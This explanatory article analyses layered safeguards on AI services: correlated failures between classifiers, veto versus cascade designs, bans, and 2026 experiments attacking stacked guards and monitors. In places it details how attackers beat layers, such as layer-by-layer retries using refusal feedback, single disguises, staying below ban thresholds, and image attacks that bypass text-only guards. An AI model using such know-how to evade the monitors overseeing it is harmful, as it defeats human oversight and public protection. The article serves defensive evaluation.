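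The attacker's words do reach account-level monitoring and human review, and a reviewer may believe a cover story in the conversation, just as a model may. These layers are protected because they don't reply. An attacker who gets an answer or a refusal within seconds can revise a message twenty times in an afternoon, but a classifier that reads the records later reveals nothing until the company acts on the account. In an older safeguards plan, Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers for this offline work than for live traffic, presumably because no user is waiting. Offline review is the closest equivalent on an AI service to Lippitt's advice to keep cavalry out of sight.

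Later review also depends on stored records, because monitors have less data to search for patterns when a service keeps less. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

### Measures that read no text

A classifier can't detect some harms from text alone, however much it reads. A security tester whose client has agreed to a test attack may send the same request as a criminal. In a description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic writes that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

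OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives some verified users more freedom. On a set of tasks that involved writing code to show that a software flaw is exploitable, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Clever wording doesn't get an attacker through an identity check, but a stolen account might. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

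A developer must also have identity checks in place before it needs them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, whatever they contain. It slows large automated attacks but does little against PAIR, which succeeds in about twenty queries. A limit low enough to stop PAIR would interrupt ordinary users in the middle of their work. An attacker with several accounts can also send several times as many requests.

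Unlike everything else in the table, removing dangerous material from the training data leaves less for an attacker to extract from the model if they get past the other safeguards.

How much a model loses when material is removed from its training data probably depends on the subject. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which developers want to keep. Anthropic, for example, counts debugging and repairing known flaws among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. A model that never saw material about cyberattacks might still work out much of it from those skills. Removal may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily work out, such as the details of a rare laboratory method. Even then, an attacker who has the missing document can paste it into the request.

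Data removal has one clear advantage over filters when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans, but the model still lacks the knowledge that was left out of its training. The disadvantage is that the developer can't restore that knowledge for selected users, the way OpenAI can relax a filter for a verified security tester.

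## How much a second layer should add, by calculation

Suppose a front-line classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and a backup layer, tested by itself, also misses one in ten. If the backup is as good at catching what the classifier missed as it is at catching everything else, multiplying the two rates gives the share of harmful requests that gets past both, which is one in a hundred. Otherwise, the figure could be anything from zero to ten in a hundred, depending on how far the misses overlap.

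### The chance that both layers miss

Call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. For each harmful request, give a layer a score of 1 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both layers miss, so the average of this product over all requests is the chance of a joint miss. By a standard rule of statistics, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together. The averages here are p₁ and p₂. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the standard deviation of each score, which for a score of this kind is √(p(1−p)). So:

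chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The correlation ρ is zero if the layers' misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to AI safeguards and points out that the usual argument for stacking them assumes that ρ is zero.

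When both miss rates are 0.10, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Independent layers (ρ = 0) let 1% of harmful requests through. At ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get through, and at ρ = 1, 10% do, the same as with either layer alone.

At ρ = 0.5, testing the backup by itself can mislead. The test would show that it catches 90% of all harmful requests, but it catches only 45% of those the classifier misses, which are the only ones that need a backup. The backup is still worth having, since it cuts the leak from 10% to 5.5%, but multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted a leak of only 1%.

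### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers argued about the same assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority output. The result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

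Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

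Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those tests. By chance they would have shared less than one failure. As a backup for the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have caught none of its failures, yet the correlation (ρ) between them is only about 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that ρ can't reach 1 unless the two failure rates are equal, so a backup can be useless even when the correlation is moderate.

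Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used data from the experiment to compare single programs with every possible group of three deciding by majority vote. On average, a single program failed about 698 times in a million and a group of three about 37 times, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed about once in a million. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one by one, the improvement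 from voting varied between 7-fold and 92-fold, and in data from another experiment it was sometimes only twofold. They concluded that nobody could reliably predict the size of the improvement.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, blamed a casual programming process for the result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose developers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures weren't independent.

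AI systems that write programs seem to share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. They found 429 tests with coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, only a threefold improvement. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, regardless of language.

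Using different models helps, but it doesn't make the failures independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. This is a reason for caution about building a classifier and its backup from one model. The sizes of these gains don't carry over to safeguards, though, because wrong programs do harm only when they form a majority, whereas a veto arrangement stops an attack if any one layer detects it.

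### Choosing a backup for its strengths

Layers can fail together even if they don't influence each other. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) explain why in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, using a model of two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. Each detector has some chance of missing any particular attack, and for that attack the two detectors' misses are independent. Over all attacks, the misses are still correlated if the attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other.

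The made-up figures below show how strong this effect can be. Layers A and B have the same weakness, and layer C has a different one.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses | A and B both miss | A and C both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 3% | 3% | 13% | 0.09% | 0.39% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 73% | 73% | 3% | 53% | 2.2% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

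Layers A and B each miss 10% of attacks, and 5.4% get past both, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.5. That correlation comes entirely from the unfamiliar attacks. Layer C misses more attacks than B on its own, but A and C together miss only about one-ninth as many as A and B together.

Littlewood and Strigini draw the same lesson for intrusion detectors, where the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. They distinguish three ways to make a system's parts fail differently. Designers can keep the parts separate, as Knight and Leveson did with their students, but then independence is the best they can hope for. They can force the parts to use different methods. Or they can tailor each part to the others' known weaknesses, which can in principle make ρ negative. For defence in depth, Littlewood and Strigini want each layer to be "especially strong against those threats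 most likely to penetrate the other layers."

A developer can do this only with test results for each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave just an average. A developer who saw only the averages in the table would choose B.

### Veto arrangements and escalation cascades

So far the backup has checked every request, as in a veto arrangement. In an escalation cascade, it checks only the requests that the first layer has flagged, and the system blocks a request only if both layers flag it.

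Suppose the first check misses 10% of harmful requests and the second independently misses 5%. In a veto arrangement, a harmful request has to get past both checks, so 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% get through. In a cascade, the second check reviews only the requests that the first flags, and it can clear them. The 10% that the first check misses get through, and so do 5% of the 90% it flags, which is another 4.5%. In total the cascade admits 14.5% of harmful requests, 29 times as many as the veto arrangement.

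A cascade lets through more requests than its first check would if it worked alone and blocked everything it flagged. The second check can only release requests that the first has flagged, so it can't catch any that the first misses. The risk gate tested on HarmBench had this weakness.

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the two checks' mistakes, the share of attacks admitted by the veto arrangement rises from 0.5% to 3.8%. The cascade improves slightly, from 14.5% to 11.2%, because more of the second check's mistakes fall on attacks that had already got through.

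Developers use cascades to save computing power and avoid false refusals. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and the second 2%, again independently. The veto arrangement then refuses 6.9% of harmless requests and the cascade only 0.1%. On a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, the veto arrangement would wrongly refuse 690,000 and the cascade 10,000. In the cascade, the second check, which uses more computing power, also runs on only about a twentieth of the traffic.

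A developer can use some of that saving to make the first check much stricter. If it misses only 1% of attacks but flags 30% of harmless requests, the cascade admits about 6% of attacks and refuses just 0.6% of harmless requests. In a veto arrangement, the same two checks would refuse 31% of harmless requests. This is the reasoning behind a first stage that checks only for a sensitive subject, like the one on GPT-6 Astra. But a cascade always admits at least as many attacks as its weaker check would alone. A system with a cascade at the front therefore needs another safeguard behind it that examines every request, such as the model's trained refusals.

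### The value of feedback

The miss rates apply to a single try, and most attackers can try again. If three independent layers each let through one try in 100, an attacker who has to pass all three at once by luck has a one in a million chance per try, and so needs about a million tries on average.

An attacker who can see which layer stopped each try may need far fewer tries. Passing the first layer takes about 100. If the attacker can keep what worked and change something else, the second and third layers take about 100 more each, for a total of about 300. A fourth layer would raise that total to about 400. For an attacker who has to rely on luck, it would raise the total from a million tries to 100 million.

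The figure of 300 tries assumes that the solutions combine, but a change that gets past the second layer might spoil what worked on the first. Suppose that each time the attacker passes a new layer, every earlier solution has an even chance of still working. The second layer then takes about 200 tries and the third about 400, so the whole attack takes about 700. That is more than twice the 300 tries needed if the solutions combine perfectly, but still far below a million.

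Many home Wi-Fi routers once had a flaw of this kind in the eight-digit PIN that let a new device join the network. *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (CERT Coordination Center, 2011) explained that an attacker could learn when the first half of the PIN was correct. The first four digits then took at most 10,000 guesses and the rest at most 1,000, because the last digit is a checksum of the others. *WiFi Protected Setup PIN Brute Force Vulnerability Discovered* (gHacks) reported that this reduced the number of attempts from 100 million to 11,000, though an attacker who knew about the checksum would have needed at most ten million to begin with. Many routers also failed to lock out a device after repeated wrong guesses, which made the attack more practical.

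Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar contrast for servers that back each other up. If the attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, the effort needed to defeat them all is roughly proportional to the number of servers. If the attacker finds a single flaw that all the servers share, the extra servers add almost no protection. The equivalent for AI safeguards is a single disguise that works on every layer. With such a disguise, getting past the three layers above would take about 100 tries, the same as getting past one.

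### What a ban is worth

If failed attempts carry no penalty, a persistent attacker can get past even a strong defence. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

Now suppose each failure carries a 20% chance of a ban. On any try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01, and fails and loses the account with probability 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198. The attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.198), or 4.8%. This is down from 63%, even though the layers are no better at detecting attacks than before.

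If the attacker can get 20 accounts, the chance of at least one success goes back up to 63%. An account lasts about five tries on average, so 20 accounts allow roughly the original 100 tries. The ban has changed the resource the attacker needs, from about 100 queries per success to about 21 accounts.

A service couldn't ban people at that rate, because it would lose its customers. If every refusal carried a 20% chance of a ban, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year and gets false refusals on 1% of them would have an 86% chance of losing the account within the year.

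A rule based on patterns, such as banning an account after five refusals within ten requests, is fairer. The attacker would get five tries and a 4.9% chance of success, almost the same as before, while a user whose false refusals came at random would hardly ever trigger the rule. But in practice false refusals cluster, and a virologist might get five in an afternoon. An attacker who knew the rule could also stay below the limit by mixing in harmless requests, which would slow the attack but not stop it.

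These calculations stop at the first success, but an attacker can keep using a jailbreak that works. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. If an attacker has a universal jailbreak and each use carries a 5% chance of detection, it will work about 20 times on average before anyone notices. If the developer then only bans the account, the attacker can use the same jailbreak from another one. If the developer also repairs the weakness, the attacker has to search for a new jailbreak.

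### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Knight and Leveson drew their million tests at random to imitate years of ordinary use. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests. In ordinary use, radar echoes would produce such inputs only by chance, but an attacker could search for them. An attacker who found one could send it repeatedly, and all eight programs would fail each time.

Miss rates and correlations are averages over some mix of requests, and Littlewood and Strigini write that in security this mix is "under the control of attackers." In the table of layers A, B and C, the pair A and B misses 5.4% of attacks when a tenth of them are unfamiliar, but 53% when all of them are. The pair A and C misses at most 2.2%, whatever mix the attacker sends. A defender who expects the attacker to adapt should therefore compare pairs by their worst row rather than their average, though this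 comparison covers only the kinds of attack in the table.

The calculations for repeated tries also assume that every try has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker learns from refusals. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each failure, the attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding within 14 tries, slightly higher than with 100 tries at a constant 1%.

Some people in computer security reject probabilities altogether because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and that probability is the right way to handle that uncertainty. They see its main use as comparing designs and exposing the assumptions behind a claim that a system is secure enough, and don't expect precise predictions from it. The difference between 0.5% and 14.5% is useful for comparing designs because no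 plausible error in the miss rates would make the cascade a better reserve than the veto arrangement.

Testing can't simply replace the assumption of independence either, if the goal is a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that at extreme levels of reliability, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. The difficulty is mostly the number of tests required. If no attack succeeds in n random tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.5% therefore takes around 600 tests without a success, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes around three million. Even then, the result holds only for attacks like those tested.

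The formula also assumes that both layers face the same text, and it's easy to measure something else by accident. Suppose a tester attacks a classifier and a backup separately, adapting the wording to each, and gets harmful answers to the same ten requests from both. This shows that neither layer protects those ten topics, but the backup might have caught the wording that beat the classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate this result from the chance that both layers miss the same prompt, which is what ρ describes.

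Neither figure gives the attack success rate against the two layers working together. An attacker needs a single prompt that gets past both, which may be much harder than beating each one separately. But one layer may change the text or the model's behaviour in a way that makes the next layer less effective. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that results for the separate layers can't show which effect is larger, so a tester has to attack the assembled system.

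## Experiments that attack assembled stacks of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a small language model, first one at a time, then some in pairs, and finally all together. One safeguard did nearly all the blocking. The other six added little protection and made the model refuse most of the harmless requests in the test. Luo and Han got much better results from stacks that relied more on trained classifiers, but they didn't choose their attacks to target those classifiers.

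### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, because it is fairly easy to jailbreak and they needed failures to compare. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and ran each attack three times, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

Their main attack was an automated search that adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced. In a second attack, a language model read the replies and rewrote its own prompts. Its budget was typically 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search. The table gives the success rate of both attacks. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that got no answer, out of 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

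| Safeguard | How it works | Search attack | Rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable by the model's own estimates | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with odd surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations early in the model's computation | 75% | 21% | 15% |
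| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier checks the request and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the search. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard.

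The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds the same string of characters to each request, but none of the fluent prompts that the search produced. The middle probe caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain wording and none after the search had reworked them. A developer who tested either safeguard only on the easier prompts would have thought it a strong backup.

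The guard model's result also depended on the attack. It let through 19% of the rewriting attack's attempts, over six times its rate under the search, although the rewriting attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Its prompts read as harmless requests, whereas the search's prompts looked like jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard in place, so the guard model may have contributed very little here. (The attacker searched separately in each condition, so the two figures don't come from the same prompts.)

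The refusal prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the search but held the rewriting attack to 7%, the lowest rate of all. A developer who tested with only the search would keep the guard model and drop the refusal prompt, while one who tested with only the rewriting attack might do the reverse.

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it the same answer twice, its verdict changed about 5% of the time. One of them also read 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 of them harmful, while the automated graders had counted 402. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 74% and 3%, but they make small differences between the weaker safeguards hard to trust.

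### Whether the layers share weaknesses

Alotaibi and Ahmed separately measured whether an attacker who adapts to each layer can get the same requests answered, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and how much gets through the whole stack.

For each safeguard, they recorded which of the 100 requests the search got answered, then calculated the correlation (ρ) between the records for each pair of safeguards. Excluding pairs with the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values at first look like strong evidence that the safeguards share blind spots.

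But the search relies partly on chance, so they also ran it repeatedly against the model with no safeguard and compared the runs. The correlation between two such runs averaged 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and by no more than 0.026. The average came from three comparisons that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so an excess of 0.026 could easily be noise.

The layers are still not independent, since most of these correlations are far above zero. But the experiment doesn't show that the agreement comes from anything the safeguards have in common, because two runs with no safeguards agree just as closely.

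Most of the correlation between safeguards seems to come from the requests. Requests to Vicuna succeed often on some topics and rarely on others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request had succeeded against the unprotected model, 71% of the average correlation disappeared. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect for intrusion detectors. A developer can't remove the part of the correlation that comes from the requests by swapping one safeguard for another.

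Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard model failed so rarely under the search that these low correlations are only weak evidence that it has different weaknesses from the rest.

To find out whether layers fail on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on all 800 final prompts from their searches. The guard model blocked 786. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, the token-anomaly filter blocked seven, and the middle probe blocked 30, so these four safeguards let the model's own answer through for nearly every prompt.

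The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1, although one estimates how probable a text is and the other reads activations. Two safeguards that do nothing also miss exactly the same attacks. To detect this, a tester has to run the same prompts with no safeguard and check whether the results change.

### The assembled stack

Each of the seven safeguards had a veto. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search against the whole stack, then again without the guard model, because its strength would have hidden any contribution from the others. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, another open model from 2023, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna.

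The prediction in the table is the share of requests that the search had got past every layer when it attacked them separately.

| Stack | Best single layer | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

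Seven of 300 attempts succeeded against the Vicuna stack when it included the guard model, compared with nine against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped.

Without it, the six remaining layers together reduced the success rate to 57.3%, from 64.7% for the best of them alone. A developer who relied on the separate tests would have expected a reduction more than twice as large. Multiplying the six separate rates gives an even less accurate estimate of 14%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so the multiplication counts them six times.

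Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but chance in the search probably explains part of it too. When they attacked the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly filter as a pair, the success rate predicted from the separate tests was 65%, and the measured rate was 72%. These two filters block almost nothing, so they have little opportunity to interact. But even with no safeguards, two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. A prediction that requires several separate searches to succeed will therefore be too low even if the layers don't interact.

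They tested three other pairs the same way. None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger layer did alone, so the second layer added no measurable protection.

On Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts against the full stack succeeded. If these were independent random tests, the true success rate would probably be below about 1%, though only for this kind of attack. But the attempts covered the same 100 requests three times. Against the six layers without the guard model, 19 attempts succeeded, slightly more than the 16 against the refusal prompt alone.

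The stack's 2.3% on Vicuna comes from the search attack, which the guard model stopped almost entirely. Against the rewriting attack, the stack would have to rely more on its other layers. The refusal prompt might stop many of those attempts, but its 7% came from a test with a small budget.

### Stacks built from trained classifiers

Luo and Han started with 19 published attacks and 15 defences. They picked five attacks that worked well on unprotected models. They then dropped the defence combinations that most damaged answers to ordinary requests, and tested the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt within a fixed budget worked. The budget went up to 80 queries, so their test allowed for persistence. They recommend three stacks for different priorities:

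| Priority | Safeguards | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input classifiers, a step that modifies the request, three exchange classifiers | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Two input classifiers, two exchange classifiers | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory | Two input classifiers | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |

The cuts are relative to each attack's success rate on the unprotected model. Answer quality is how often a judging model preferred the protected model's answers to those of a reference model.

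Stacking clearly helped here. The best single input classifier, WildGuard, cut attack success by 79.9%, while the security stack cut it by more than 97%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the stacks also cut attack success by between 85% and 100% for a different set of harmful requests.

Each added classifier reduced attack success by less than the one before. When reading the exchange, Llama Guard cut attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. Together they cut it by 83.7%, but if their misses had been independent, the reduction would have been roughly 90%. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models. A third classifier, GuardReasoner, cut attack success by 67.2% alone but added just three percentage points to the pair's reduction, and a fourth added less than one.

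These stacks did much better than the one around Vicuna for at least two reasons. First, most of their layers were trained classifiers, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack contained only one large classifier of that kind. Second, Luo and Han selected attacks that beat unprotected models, which they acknowledge may leave out attacks designed for a particular defence, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used a search that adapted to the safeguards it was attacking. We can't tell from the two studies which difference matters more, because nobody ran the adaptive search against Luo and Han's stacks.

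Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models of the time, partly because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs. Both studies used only single-message attacks, so neither measures how well a stack works against attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation.

### Similar and dissimilar layers

If classifiers overlap because they work in similar ways, a developer might do better to pair one with a very different kind of safeguard. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using safeguards that check each action, such as running a command or changing a file, before an AI agent takes it.

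The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. One layer was a list of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text. The others were general-purpose language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence. Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection as each pair. If asking a human to review an action doesn't count as stopping it, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge to 1.9 to 2.1.

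Using a second judge from another company didn't solve the problem. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to about 1.3 layers.

Combining different methods helps only if each is good at the task. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas they didn't cover well. Yang then added an extra set of rules for cloud services. This cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing as a backup to any group of three judges, because the judges had already caught the same actions.

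Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in this experiment. Yang warns that someone who has studied the rules could word an action to avoid them all, so the rules and judges may not stay nearly independent under a deliberate attack. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

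### Blocking what the model would refuse anyway

A classifier can look effective by blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but almost none of those prompts would have worked without the probe, so blocking them made little difference.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, examined this overlap with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The experiment used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that varied in bluntness. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that the rewording had not changed what the requests meant. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

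Karne then tested seven monitors, four that read the text and three that read the model's activations. They also flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect. All seven caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The most extreme was Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. The monitors and Gemma both seemed to treat blunt language as a sign of harm, so they failed on the same requests even though nobody was optimising an attack against them.

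This is a serious problem for a backup, but further training may reduce it. Karne trained one text classifier further on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness. The classifier then detected 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. It also flagged about 9% of harmless requests containing a violent-sounding word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4%.

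This kind of overlap can be hard to see in published results because they often count every refusal as a success for the safeguard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guard's blocks and the model's own refusals separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. In one test, they sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text. A guard that could read images blocked 99. A text-only guard blocked none, but the model behind it refused 91. Counting only total refusals would have made the two guards look almost equally good.

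The difference was obvious with a model that was more willing to answer. Without a guard, 60% of the attacks using pictures succeeded. The success rate was 59% with one text-only guard, 61% with another, and 2% with the guard that could read images. The text-only guards left a flank open because the attack came through images, which they didn't read.

Zhang and colleagues found that testers can also misjudge a guard by giving it the original request instead of the disguised version an attacker would send. A text guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in 100 when it received the disguised version, as it would in real use, but 98 in 100 when it received the original. They found that several published testing programs make this mistake easy because the software doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

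### The cost in false refusals

Under a veto arrangement, a harmless request also has to get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests, both separately and as an assembled stack. In the separate tests, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. All three repetitions gave the same result.

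Chance in the search can't explain this gap, because nobody searches for harmless prompts. The layers seem to interact here. The refusal prompt changes the instructions the model reads, and the perturbation vote changes the request and then chooses among several answers. Together they can produce a refusal that neither would cause alone.

The guard model alone refused 26 of these harmless requests and let through nine of 300 attacks. Adding the other six safeguards raised the number of harmless requests refused to 83 and reduced the number of successful attacks to seven. On this evidence, a developer protecting Vicuna would do better to use the guard model alone.

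These harmless requests were harder than ordinary traffic because each was a counterpart to a harmful one. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but at the same setting it blocked 26% of these requests. They also tried 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals. The stack refused 398 of them, while Vicuna alone refused 16%. On Llama-2, the stack refused every request in both sets, but Llama-2 without safeguards already refused half of one set and 88% of the other.

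Stacks of trained classifiers interfered less with harmless requests. Luo and Han tested their recommended stacks on the two newer models using XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Without safeguards, neither model rejected any. The stacks with four or six safeguards rejected 7% to 8%, and the pair of input classifiers rejected 1.2%. Many of the rejected requests were odd borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details.

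*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found a similar increase in unwanted refusals after adding a single filter, called Jev. Refusals on the same 250 prompts rose from three to 27, and the filter caused 24 of them. (One of the original three was a harmless answer that the software had misclassified as a refusal.) The filter also blocked 517 of 520 harmful requests from another test set, 349 of which the model had answered without it. That is a large benefit, but these were plain requests, not jailbreaks adapted to the filter.

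A fair test of a second layer should compare it with simply making the first one stricter. Karne did this using the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the best single monitor missed 153 of these requests. Adding a second monitor set to the same 1% rate reduced the misses to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that higher rate, the best monitor alone missed 116, so most of the apparent gain came from tolerating more false flags.

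When Karne held the whole stack to 1%, each monitor needed a stricter standard for flagging requests. No pair of monitors then beat the best single monitor when either one could flag a request alone. The best pair missed 163 requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores worked better for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. That pair no longer worked as a front line and a reserve, because neither monitor could block a request alone.

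## Experiments on jailbreaks carried out in several steps

Backup layers usually helped in experiments on all four kinds of multi-step jailbreak, but in several cases most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker adapted to them.

### Trying again after a refusal

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji measured how much protection a defence gives when the attacker can retry. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. First they sent one fixed prompt for each request. Then another language model acted as the attacker, making up to ten attempts at each request and able to rewrite its prompt after each failure.

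Both tests covered four set-ups. The first had no added defence. The second added a "self-reminder" after the user's message, instructing the model to decline harmful requests. The third, called spotlighting, put markers around the message and instructed the model to treat everything between them as data. The fourth, the layered defence, used both of these and then had the model review its own answer in a fresh context. The table gives the attack success rates.

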